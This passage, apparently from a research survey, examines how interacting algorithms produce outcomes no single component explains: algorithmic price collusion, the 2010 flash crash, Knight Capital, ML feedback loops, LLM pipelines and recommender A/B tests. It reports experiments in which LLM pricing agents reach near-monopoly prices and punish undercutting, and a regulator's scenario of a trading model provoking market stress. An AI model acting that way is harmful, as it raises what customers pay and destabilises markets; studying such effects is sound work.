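We would expect this pattern if the effect came from the interaction. Software that only predicted demand better or saved labour should also have helped a station whose competitor still set prices by hand. Someone who studied only single adopters would have correctly found that the software did not raise their margins, but would have been wrong to expect the same in a market where everyone used it. The comparison does not identify the mechanism, because punishment, coupled estimates and correlated data could each raise margins when both firms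 use the software.

Prices may sometimes rise without two adopters. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. According to Lee, there is substantial empirical evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices, but Wu and Zeevi call the empirical evidence on algorithmic collusion sparse.

### Language models as price-setters

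Q-learning algorithms need a long and costly period of training in the market before they price well, whereas a language model is already trained on a large body of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether such models also reach high prices. Two agents built on GPT-4 each set the price of one product for 300 periods. In every period, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The agents were instructed to seek the highest long-run profit. The instructions did not reveal the demand curve, suggest cooperation or mention that the competitor was a computer.

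The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the Nash level with both, but the first set led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first set also had the information about undercutting, since they answered correctly when the researchers asked about it. A business owner choosing between the two sets would have little reason to expect the choice to affect what customers pay.

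Agents with the first instructions also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this text affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to early periods, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and had it set a price again. They did this about 3,000 times, using three such sentences for both agents in all 42 runs at 12 different periods. The agents then set substantially higher prices. The experiment is stronger evidence that the text affected prices than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its choice.

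The prices themselves also fit a pattern of reward and punishment. On average, an agent cut its price after its competitor did, and the response faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues could not determine what in the model's training produces the tendency to avoid price wars. They report that the main results hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Both agents in the main experiment used the same model, so the results cannot separate a model's general tendency to charge high prices from the effect of being paired with a copy of itself.

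### Markets of different models

Lee put four sellers in a similar market and varied which models ran them, using inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. There were 11 combinations, each with 20 runs of 200 periods. Lee's index of collusion is 0 if the sellers earn the Nash profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit.

When all four sellers used the same model, the index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT figure was negative because the sellers drove customers away with an average price of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, not because they competed fiercely.

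If each model behaved the same way regardless of which other models were in the market, the results in a mixed market might fall near the average of those in the corresponding single-model markets.

| Models in the market | Average of the single-model markets | Result in the mixed market |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 |
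| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Several differences are large, but the evidence for each is weak. None of the seven is statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for seven comparisons, although the difference for the market with all four models is significant on a second test. The result for Gemini and GPT was 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten. The mixed markets as a group did not differ significantly from the single-model ones.

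Lee attributes the pattern to the models' opening prices and to when they stop reacting to competitors. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped responding to competitors. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices because they started higher. This is partly a component-level explanation, since anyone could measure a model's opening price in isolation, but how far prices fall before settling still depends on the other sellers. Lee had predicted that mixing models would reduce collusion and arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new combinations of models.

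The effect of GPT on stability is much clearer. Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT and in only 11 of the 100 runs with it. When Gemini ran all the sellers, prices settled in 19 of 20 runs, but when GPT ran two of the four, they settled in only 1 of 20. An engineer who saw a Gemini seller's price changing month after month could easily look for the fault in that seller's program when the cause was a GPT seller.

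Responsibility for high prices is harder to assign. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. DeepSeek's index was 0.87, up from 0.24 in its own markets, while Gemini's was 0.59. Gemini kept the price high, and DeepSeek made more money by charging slightly less. An authority that fined the firm leading the price would therefore penalise the one that gained least, but fining the firm that gained most would penalise one that had undercut its competitors.

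## Trading algorithms and the reconstruction of market crashes

Financial exchanges keep much better records than researchers can usually get from shops. They store every order with its arrival time, and US regulators can look up the account that placed it. If missing data were the main obstacle to understanding what interacting algorithms do, a market crash should be one of the easier cases to explain.

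### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4% for the day when they fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Staff of the US stock market regulator (the SEC) and the futures regulator (the CFTC) wrote the main official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

The fall began in Chicago in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. An *order book* lists traders' unfilled offers to buy and sell. Someone who wants to sell immediately accepts the highest offer to buy and, when the offers at that price run out, has to accept a lower price.

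At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The report does not name the company, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company had used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The 6 May sale took about 20 minutes.

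High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and rarely hold a position for long, were among the first buyers. So were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, spreading the fall from Chicago to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought, mostly to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

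This resale raised the trading volume, and the fund's program sold more when volume rose. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, E-mini volume grew from 73,880 contracts in the five minutes after 2:30 to 247,653 in the five minutes after 2:40. A seller aiming for 9% of volume would have gone from selling about 1,300 contracts a minute to about 4,500.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts being traded in the next minute, counting resales, and that unrelated trading stays at *B* contracts a minute. If this minute's volume is *V*, the next minute's is *B* + 0.09*kV*. With *k* = 5, volume settles at 1.8 times *B*, and with *k* = 10 it settles at 10 times *B*. If *k* is above about 11, volume grows until something else stops it. The fund company chose the 9% rate, but *k* depended on how often other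 firms' programs resold contracts to each other.

Meanwhile, buyers were leaving the market. Many firms had set their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. By 2:45:28, offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. According to CME Group, trading resumed at 1056.75, slightly above the last price, and reached 1097 within three minutes.

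The disruption in individual shares was worse after the pause than before it. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so while the price was rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* also reports that the firm sold until 2:51. The program therefore sold faster during the recovery than during the fall, even though it followed the same rule, so the size of the sale cannot explain the crash without an account of who was willing to buy.

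### Why the buyers could not cope

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders behaved differently that afternoon. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with current and recent price changes, and found that the relationship did not change when prices collapsed. In a 2014 version of the paper, they remark that a reader shown charts of these holdings for the four days, without dates or prices, could not tell on which day the crash happened.

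This is a particularly clear case where explaining the components fails to explain the system. Someone who had studied the high-frequency traders for the previous three days could have predicted their behavior on the fourth, but would have had no reason to expect a crash.

The amount they were asked to absorb did change. Over the four days, the high-frequency traders and slower market makers, who also buy and sell without building up large holdings, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, while the fund was selling 75,000. The 2014 version concludes that high-frequency traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it, since they took the last contracts available at a price before slower traders could. Both claims can be true if "cause" means a change in behaviour that set off the crash, which is what the researchers tested for.

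Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, give a reason why buyers in other markets did not absorb more of the selling. They offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the fund to rely on buyers in Chicago. Their account fits with the official report, which explains where the selling came from, and with Kirilenko and colleagues, who explain why the usual intermediaries could not absorb it.

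Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the official narrative drew partly on an early draft by Kirilenko and colleagues. The data are also confidential, and the researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would ever independently validate their results. The CFTC closed academic access to the data after the researchers first published their results.

The sell-order account also has critics, who point out that the 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5% of the 5.1 million traded that day. This objection is not very strong, because much of that volume was the same contracts passing between traders who did not intend to keep them. The 6,000 contracts that intermediaries were willing to hold are a better comparison.

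Nanex, a market data company, made the more specific objection that the fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, and only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers. Such a program could not itself have used up the offers to buy. Menkveld and Yueshen settled this disagreement using the fund's own trading data. They found that half its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

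The cause of the recovery is less settled. The most obvious explanation is the five-second pause, which gave buyers time to return. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) proposes another. As the crash began, reports of some trades in a large S&P 500 fund began reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned once the labels showed that the reports were late. But the delays may only have been a symptom of heavy trading. The researchers call the idea preliminary and say that choosing between these explanations would require private information from firms about which data feeds their programs used and when the programs withdrew.

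### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. Fortune (2015) noted that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a role in the crash. Sarao used *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. One of his programs placed several large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they were unlikely to trade. Other traders saw the orders and expected heavy selling, and Sarao could then buy at a lower price.

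Sarao admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) that he switched on this program about 14 times on 6 May. While it ran, his orders made up over 20% of the sell side of the order book on average. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, the main run lasted from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. If these are Chicago times, it ended about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

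Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They measured how imbalances in the order book affected later prices on several days, and found little or no effect from orders as far from the current price as his. They also argue that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. His record supports this, since he used the program on the two previous days, and more than 3,600 times in all, without a similar crash.

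But they concede that they cannot rule out Sarao as a cause, because some firms' programs may have checked for imbalances deep in the order book and stopped buying when they found one. The order records show only what each program did under that day's conditions. Whether the crash would have happened without Sarao depends on what those programs would have done under different conditions. An investigator would need the programs themselves to find that out, even if the records had more precise time stamps.

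The court did not need to answer that question. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, which depend on intent to deceive, and the facts he admitted do not include causing the crash. The CFTC (2015) had alleged only that he contributed to the conditions that led to it. In a separate settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May, the day of the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. His share of responsibility for it remains unknown.

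### A price swing without a culprit

Investigators of the 2010 crash could start from a large seller, but those who studied the swing in US government bond prices on 15 October 2014 found nothing similar. The ten-year yield, which falls when the bond's price rises, moved across a range of 37 basis points (0.37 percentage points) during the day but closed only 6 basis points below where it opened, according to Proskauer. Much of the movement came in the 12 minutes after 9:33 a.m. Treasury & Risk (2015) reported that larger moves within a day had happened only three times since 1998, each after a major policy announcement.

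Five US agencies investigated for nine months, using non-public data, for the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). They found that banks offered few or no prices for about six minutes, and that high-frequency firms were often on both sides of the same trade. Their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement". The New York Fed lists several possible contributing factors, including worries about global growth and Ebola.

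This finding could be correct, since an event may have no single cause, as with the booksellers' price spiral. But a list of factors that "may have contributed" falls well short of explaining the event, because it does not establish which factors were necessary or how they combined. The official report on the 2010 crash at least described a sequence in which each step made the next more likely.

### Knight Capital

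Investigators can identify the cause of a failure with confidence when one component did not work as specified. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new software to only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. The eighth server still had that function, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more orders. Knight made some four million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

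The other firms' programs affected how much money Knight lost, but Knight's own software and deployment records were enough to find the fault. In the flash crash, by contrast, the fund's program followed its users' instructions, and the high-frequency traders behaved as they usually did.

Even so, Knight's staff could not find the fault while it was happening. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran the old function too.

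### Automatic liquidation and official warnings

A more recent crash involved rules that were largely public. On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Many crypto traders borrow to take positions worth much more than their own money. When losses nearly use up that money, the exchange's software closes the position, by selling if the trader had bet on a rise. The sale pushes the price down and may bring other traders to the same limit. CoinGlass, a data company, counted over $19 billion of positions closed this way within a day. It warned that the true total was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one such closure per second.

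Few people disputed the mechanism, but they disagreed about Binance's role. USDe, a token designed to be worth $1, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to $1 elsewhere, and traders had been using it as security for their positions. Binance compensated users but said the wider market had bottomed out about 15 minutes before USDe's price diverged from $1. If that timing is right, the token's fall cannot have caused the main drop, although it may have forced more sales afterwards.

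None of these crashes required modern AI, since programs with fixed rules were enough. In November 2024, however, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data could lead firms to trade in the same direction. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. Neither body presented these risks as the explanation of a past crash.

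If the Bank's scenario happened, investigators would have a problem they did not have with Knight, because a program that keeps learning may have a different rule by the time they ask to see it. Unless the firm had saved a copy from the day of the crash, nobody could test what the program would have done in other conditions.

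## Entanglement and hidden feedback loops in production machine learning

Engineers at a company that builds its own machine-learning models often cannot predict what a small change will do, even though they can read all of the code and rerun any part of it. Investigators of the market crashes lacked that access to other firms' programs.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by a group of Google engineers, is an influential account of why machine learning systems are hard to maintain. Technical debt is the extra work that building software quickly creates later. An ordinary software module has a specification, so an engineer can rewrite it internally without disturbing the code that uses it. Companies use machine learning when nobody can write such a specification without relying on data, and other systems then come to depend on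 behaviour that nobody wrote down. The paper draws on years of experience at Google rather than on experiments, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

### Changing anything changes everything

Models or inputs are *entangled* when changing one changes the right settings for the others. Sculley and colleagues summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

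Suppose the quantity to predict is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂. Both inputs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A model that minimises its average squared error gives each input a weight of 1. Then another team stops supplying *x*₂, and the engineers refit the model with *x*₁ alone. Its best weight is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance:

(1 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.8.

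Although *x*₁ itself has not changed, its weight is higher because it now also stands in for *x*₂. This is the same omitted-variable bias that misled the oblivious sellers. Anyone who read the weight as the effect of *x*₁ would think that effect had nearly doubled.

Adding random noise with a variance of 0.36 to *x*₂, instead of removing it, also changes the best weights, from 1 and 1 to 1.4 and 0.5. If the engineers have dropped *x*₂ and its correlation with *x*₁ later falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the squared error of their one-input model rises from 0.36 to 0.84, even though the distribution of *x*₁ has not changed.

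If the correlation were 0, dropping *x*₂ would leave the other weight at 1, so the slogan is an overstatement. An engineer who knew the correlations could calculate every number above in advance. The calculation becomes hard when a model has hundreds of inputs from different teams, and some of those inputs are the outputs of other models that keep changing.

### Corrections and undeclared consumers

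A delivery company's model underestimates rural delivery times by 10 minutes. A second team needs better rural estimates, so it trains a small model that learns to add 10 minutes to the first model's predictions. When the first team fixes its model, the second team's predictions become 10 minutes too long.

Sculley and colleagues call a stack of such models a *correction cascade*. It can end in an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They suggest giving the original model an input that distinguishes the special cases, so it can learn the correction, or building a separate model.

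Either solution requires the first team to know about the second. An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output without the owner's knowledge, perhaps by reading it from a log file. Engineers in a hurry tend to use the most convenient signal. The first team may then test its fix thoroughly, see an improvement on every test, and still break a product it doesn't know about.

Couplings like these can also form loops. In a *direct feedback loop*, a model influences its own future training data. For example, a lender has repayment data only for the applicants its model approved. The lender can weaken this loop by approving a few applicants at random.

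In a *hidden feedback loop*, two systems influence each other only through their effects on the world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them, and a change to either alters what visitors click on. The systems can also belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues describe two investment firms with separate stock-prediction models, where an improvement or a bug in one changes the trades made by the other. The firms share no code or data files, so neither would find the connection by searching its own software.

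### Improvements that make a system worse

The delivery company could try to solve its problem by retraining the second model, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that this does not always work. The paper defines a *self-defeating improvement* as one that makes a model better at its own task but worsens a downstream model that uses its output, even after the downstream model is retrained.

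Suppose two models estimate the same quantity and a third averages their estimates. If the two models' errors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average has an error variance of 0.5. If engineers then replace one model with a better one whose error variance is 0.8, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the other model's, the error variance of the average rises to 0.85. Retraining the third model to use the best weights lowers this only to 0.80, because the two estimates now contain almost the same information.

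Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a more realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. An upstream model estimates *disparity*, the sideways shift of each point between the left and right images. The system divides a constant by the disparity to get distance, then passes the result to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. The original upstream model was trained to minimise errors in distance. The improved version was trained to minimise errors in disparity instead, which reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. They retrained the detectors for each version and measured their average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better.

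| Detector | With the original model | With the improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The drop with cars probably occurred because most of them are far away. If the constant is 400, an error of one pixel turns a distance of 10 metres into 10.3 and one of 50 metres into 57. The improved model made smaller disparity errors within 20 metres and larger ones beyond that.

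The pedestrian detector was tested only on pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved upstream model was more accurate, so it should have benefited. But it had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines the improved model made noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained only on nearby pedestrians, the improved model gave better results with both types of detector. With Point-RCNN, however, the best score after this change was 34.20, about the same as with the original upstream model and training data.

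The new upstream model was an improvement only by a measure that suited neither detector, but any team whose model has many users is in the same situation. The experiment involves no feedback loop, since information flows only from the upstream model to the detectors. It also covers one system, and the losses for cars are only about one point.

### A mathematical model of hidden loops

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, studied what happens over many rounds when a model learns partly from its own predictions. This could happen to a model that predicts house prices if buyers and sellers consult it, because its next training data would include the prices they agreed on.

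They describe the data at step *t* by a probability density *f*ₜ. A mapping Dₜ covers everything that happens in one step, including training, prediction and the mixing of predictions into the data:

*f*ₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(*f*ₜ).

They call this a *repeated learning process*, and apply it to the model's errors, meaning the differences between recorded values and predictions. Their main theorem assumes that the density of the errors always stays below a curve of fixed shape *g*, which may become narrower or wider. With one predicted quantity, the condition is

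*f*ₜ(*x*) ≤ ψₜ · |*g*(ψₜ*x*)|,

where *g* has a finite area and ψₜ sets how tall and narrow the curve is. If ψₜ grows without limit, all the errors gather at zero, a limit that mathematicians call a delta function. If ψₜ falls to zero, the errors spread so widely that any fixed range eventually contains almost none of them. Veprikov and colleagues call this limit a "zero distribution". They call the first case a positive loop and the second a negative loop, which may confuse engineers, who usually call a loop positive when it enlarges disturbances.

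Two settings determined the outcome in their simulations. *Usage*, *p*, is the chance that a prediction influences a record. *Adherence*, *s*, sets how widely the influenced records scatter around the prediction. The variance of this scatter is *s* times the model's current mean squared error, so *s* = 0 means that people follow the prediction exactly.

If we assume that all the records turn over between trainings and that the predictions themselves barely move, the variance *v* of the errors roughly follows

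*v*ₜ₊₁ = *p* · *s* · *v*ₜ + (1 − *p*) · *v*₀.

The errors vanish when *p* = 1 and *s* = 0. Their variance triples every round when *p* = 1 and *s* = 3, and settles at 99% of its starting value when *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.9. Veprikov and colleagues tested these three pairs of settings and found the same pattern, with errors that collapsed, spread or stayed nearly constant.

They tested the theory on two synthetic data sets, one linear and one nonlinear, each with 2,000 items and ten features. All three models were forms of linear regression. They acknowledge that real people may follow predictions more closely at some times than at others. The theorem also does little to help predict which limit a real system will approach, because using it requires finding a suitable ψₜ and *g*, and the paper leaves the construction of *g* to later research.

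A second, more practical theorem shows that ψₜ has the form *a*ᵗ if the loop works the same way at every step and simply rescales the errors. The logarithm of the density at zero then follows a straight line, which engineers could extend from a short record. In simulations with *p* = 1 and *s* = 3, a line fitted well when the procedure stayed the same throughout, but poorly when the procedure gradually used up the original data.

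Engineers would probably find the collapse of errors the harder of the two limits to notice. If everyone paid the price that the housing model predicted, its measured accuracy would be perfect even if its first predictions had been badly wrong. The company would have no explanation of the prices apart from its own model.

### Pipelines built from language models

Many developers now split a task among several calls to a language model, each with its own instructions. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy such pipelines lose when each stage receives only the previous stage's output. One four-stage pipeline built on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, solved 15.0% of a set of mathematics problems. It solved 55.5% when every stage also received the original problem, while a single call to the same model solved 79.5%.

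The loss depended heavily on how one stage of a three-stage pipeline passed on its information. The loss was 4.5 percentage points when that stage wrote prose that kept the relationships between the quantities, 7.0 points when it wrote a list that kept them, and 11.5 points when it wrote prose that left them out. When it wrote a list without the relationships, the loss was 36.5 points, compared with the 14.0 points expected if the two effects added up.

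Repairs could also make results worse. When Bu and colleagues showed the original problem again to the stage before the faulty handover, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell for all seven models they tested, by 0.5 to 7 points. Showing it to the stage after the handover worked better for every model. The study used open models with at most 24 billion parameters, so the losses may be smaller with the strongest commercial models.

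Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, report something closer to a self-defeating improvement. Their customer-service agent has four modules, which rewrite the request, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. They replaced each module's output in turn with a stronger model's and found that the tool-choosing module, or router, was the main source of failures. They then added five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's instructions and tested the agent on 111 new tasks.

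The failure score averaged 1.87 when the agent's first action was right and 4.69 when it was wrong. The corrections raised the score by 0.24 for the agent built on GPT-4o mini and by 0.68 for the one built on Qwen3-32B, and hardly changed it for the one built on Llama 4 Scout. Similar corrections to the module that rewrites requests lowered the score for all three agents, though none of these reductions was statistically significant on its own.

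Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, but another of their results makes this doubtful. When they replaced the router's output with the correct action, the score for GPT-4o mini improved by about 2 points. If a later module had relied on the old mistakes, it should have done worse. The added examples may instead have made the router's choices worse. The experiment still supports the paper's title, since finding the faulty module did not show how to repair the system.

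Evidence also suggests that some of these systems are simpler than they look. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components commonly added to agents, including tools, planning and memory. On a question-answering test with an 8-billion-parameter model, tools alone scored 0.233 and all five components together scored 0.177. Yet summing a separate effect for each component accounted for 92% of the variation among the 32 scores, and including pairwise interactions made predictions worse. Explaining the scores component by component therefore worked quite well, though tools mattered so much more than the rest that they would dominate any such fit. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the differences between combinations almost disappeared.

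### Remedies inside a company and beyond it

Sculley and colleagues recommend isolating models from each other and combining only their outputs, although the averaging example shows that this may entangle them again. Engineers can also keep a frozen version of an input until they have checked its replacement, but they must then maintain several versions and use older data. Finally, the paper recommends labelling every data source and restricting access to it, which would have protected the delivery company by letting software list every consumer of a signal before anyone changed it.

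Wu and colleagues explain why large companies often can't train all their models together. Some models need retraining every few hours, while others are too expensive to retrain that often. An upstream model may also have thousands of dependents with conflicting requirements, and some models belong to a cloud provider.

The cloud provider's customers face a harder version of the problem, because they can name a fixed version of a rented model in their code but cannot keep it after the provider withdraws it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined public code that had used models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% of the changes away from a retired model came after its shutdown date. Not all of these applications had broken, but some had failed without an error message, including one that identified every animal's breed as Golden Retriever. Applications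 that already had a software layer for switching between models made the change late about as often as those without one. Longer notice seems to help. About one in seven changes came late for an OpenAI service with a year's notice, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days. However, customers had to rewrite their code to leave the OpenAI service, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead.

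Even a customer who switches to a new model in good time may not know what has changed. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the model became reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions, with its success rate on each falling by at least 20 points. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under marking that ignored small differences in format. A program that expected the exact format would stop working, even though a person reading the answers might notice no change.

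Customers may also depend on model behavior they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that after a model update, large declines were almost twice as common for requirements missing from the prompt as for those stated in it. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. The provider could not have listed everyone who relied on that, because the customers themselves may not have known. Customers can protect themselves with their own tests. The company Tursio reported in *Prompt Migration* (2025) that its first move to a new model took a couple of months, and that a structured process with a set of tests cut this to a couple of weeks.

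None of these measures would reveal the loop between the two investment firms. Even a complete map of each firm's data sources would show the stock price as an outside input. A firm that suspected a loop could vary its trades at random and check whether later prices responded, much as the lender approves some applicants at random. A response would show that other traders were reacting, but not which firm's model was responsible.

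## Recommender systems: why a change can act differently on a whole population

A *recommender system* is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user, usually by predicting what that user will watch, click or buy. The companies that run these systems can test a change by randomly choosing which of their millions of users get it, but the result can differ from what would happen if everyone got it.

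### Two feedback loops

On a video platform, the system scores each video and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Users can only watch what they are shown, and the system later trains on what they watched, so it learns little about low-scoring videos, just as a lender learns little about the applicants it rejects.

A slower loop involves the people who make the videos. If long videos start getting more views, some creators will make longer videos, which changes what the system has available to recommend. Creators have little reason to respond to a ranking that only 1% of viewers see during a small test, so this loop barely operates until the company gives the new ranking to everyone.

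### What a randomised test measures

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns some users to a new algorithm and the rest to the old one, then compares the averages of the two groups. The company wants to know the *global treatment effect*, the difference between giving the change to everyone and giving it to no one. The test measures this correctly if each user's behaviour doesn't depend on which algorithm other users have. *Interference* occurs when users with the new algorithm influence those with the old one, which biases the comparison.

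*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes *symbiosis bias*, a form of interference that occurs when both algorithms in an A/B test train on the same pool of data. Each algorithm's results then depend partly on data that the other one generated.

In an invented example, a new algorithm shows people more untested videos and so discovers good ones that the old algorithm would have missed. If all users have the new algorithm, they click 12 times per 100 views, and if none have it, they click 8 times. The global treatment effect is therefore 4 clicks per 100 views. The company runs a test with half its users on each algorithm. Both algorithms train on the shared data, so the old one learns about the newly discovered videos and recommends them too. Its users click 11 times per 100 views, compared with 11.5 for users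 of the new algorithm, so the company measures an effect of only 0.5.

The size of the error depends on the share of users who have the new algorithm. In Brennan and colleagues' model, the influences of other users add up, so each group's clicks follow a straight line as that share grows. The four figures above are enough to draw both lines.

| Share of users with the new algorithm | Clicks, new algorithm | Clicks, old algorithm | Measured effect |
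|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.05 | 8.3 | 2.75 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 11.9 | 13.4 | −1.5 |

The true effect is 4 in every row. In the last row, the old algorithm appears better because it recommends the good new videos without showing its own users the bad ones. A company that launched the new algorithm but kept 10% of users on the old one as a check would conclude that the launch had been a mistake.

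### A test across countries

Brennan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, looked for this bias in a 25% test on a large commercial recommender system. The test assigned whole countries at random, and the new algorithm boosted recently published content. They calculated how much each country's viewing had overlapped with that of the treated countries before the test began.

Among untreated countries, those with more overlap watched more of the recent content during the test, even though their own algorithm did not boost it. Among treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if data about recent content leaked from treated countries into the recommendations of similar untreated ones.

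However, the overlap between countries was not random, and countries with similar tastes may have become interested in the same new releases for other reasons. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not fully rigorous. It also doesn't estimate how far the bias moved the test's overall result away from the global treatment effect.

### Keeping the groups apart

Companies can design tests that reduce the bias, at a cost.

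| Design | How it reduces interference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise clusters of similar users | Users mostly influence others who have the same algorithm | Less precise estimates, and some influence still crosses between clusters |
| Separate the training data | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Each has less data, which may harm one more than the other |
| Separate both users and items | Treated users see only treated items | Each algorithm also has fewer items to recommend |
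| Switch all users back and forth | Everyone has the same algorithm at any one time | Effects carry over between periods, and demand changes with time |

Brennan and colleagues simulated the first three designs with 100 users and 1,000 items, comparing four algorithms two at a time. In the worst cases, an ordinary test exaggerated the rate at which users took up items nearly tenfold. All three designs reduced the bias. In the setting they report in most detail, separating users and items worked best and clustering worked least well, but clustering did not introduce a new bias by depriving the algorithms of data. Their theory suggests that the best design depends on how cleanly users fall into clusters, so this ranking may not hold on a real platform.

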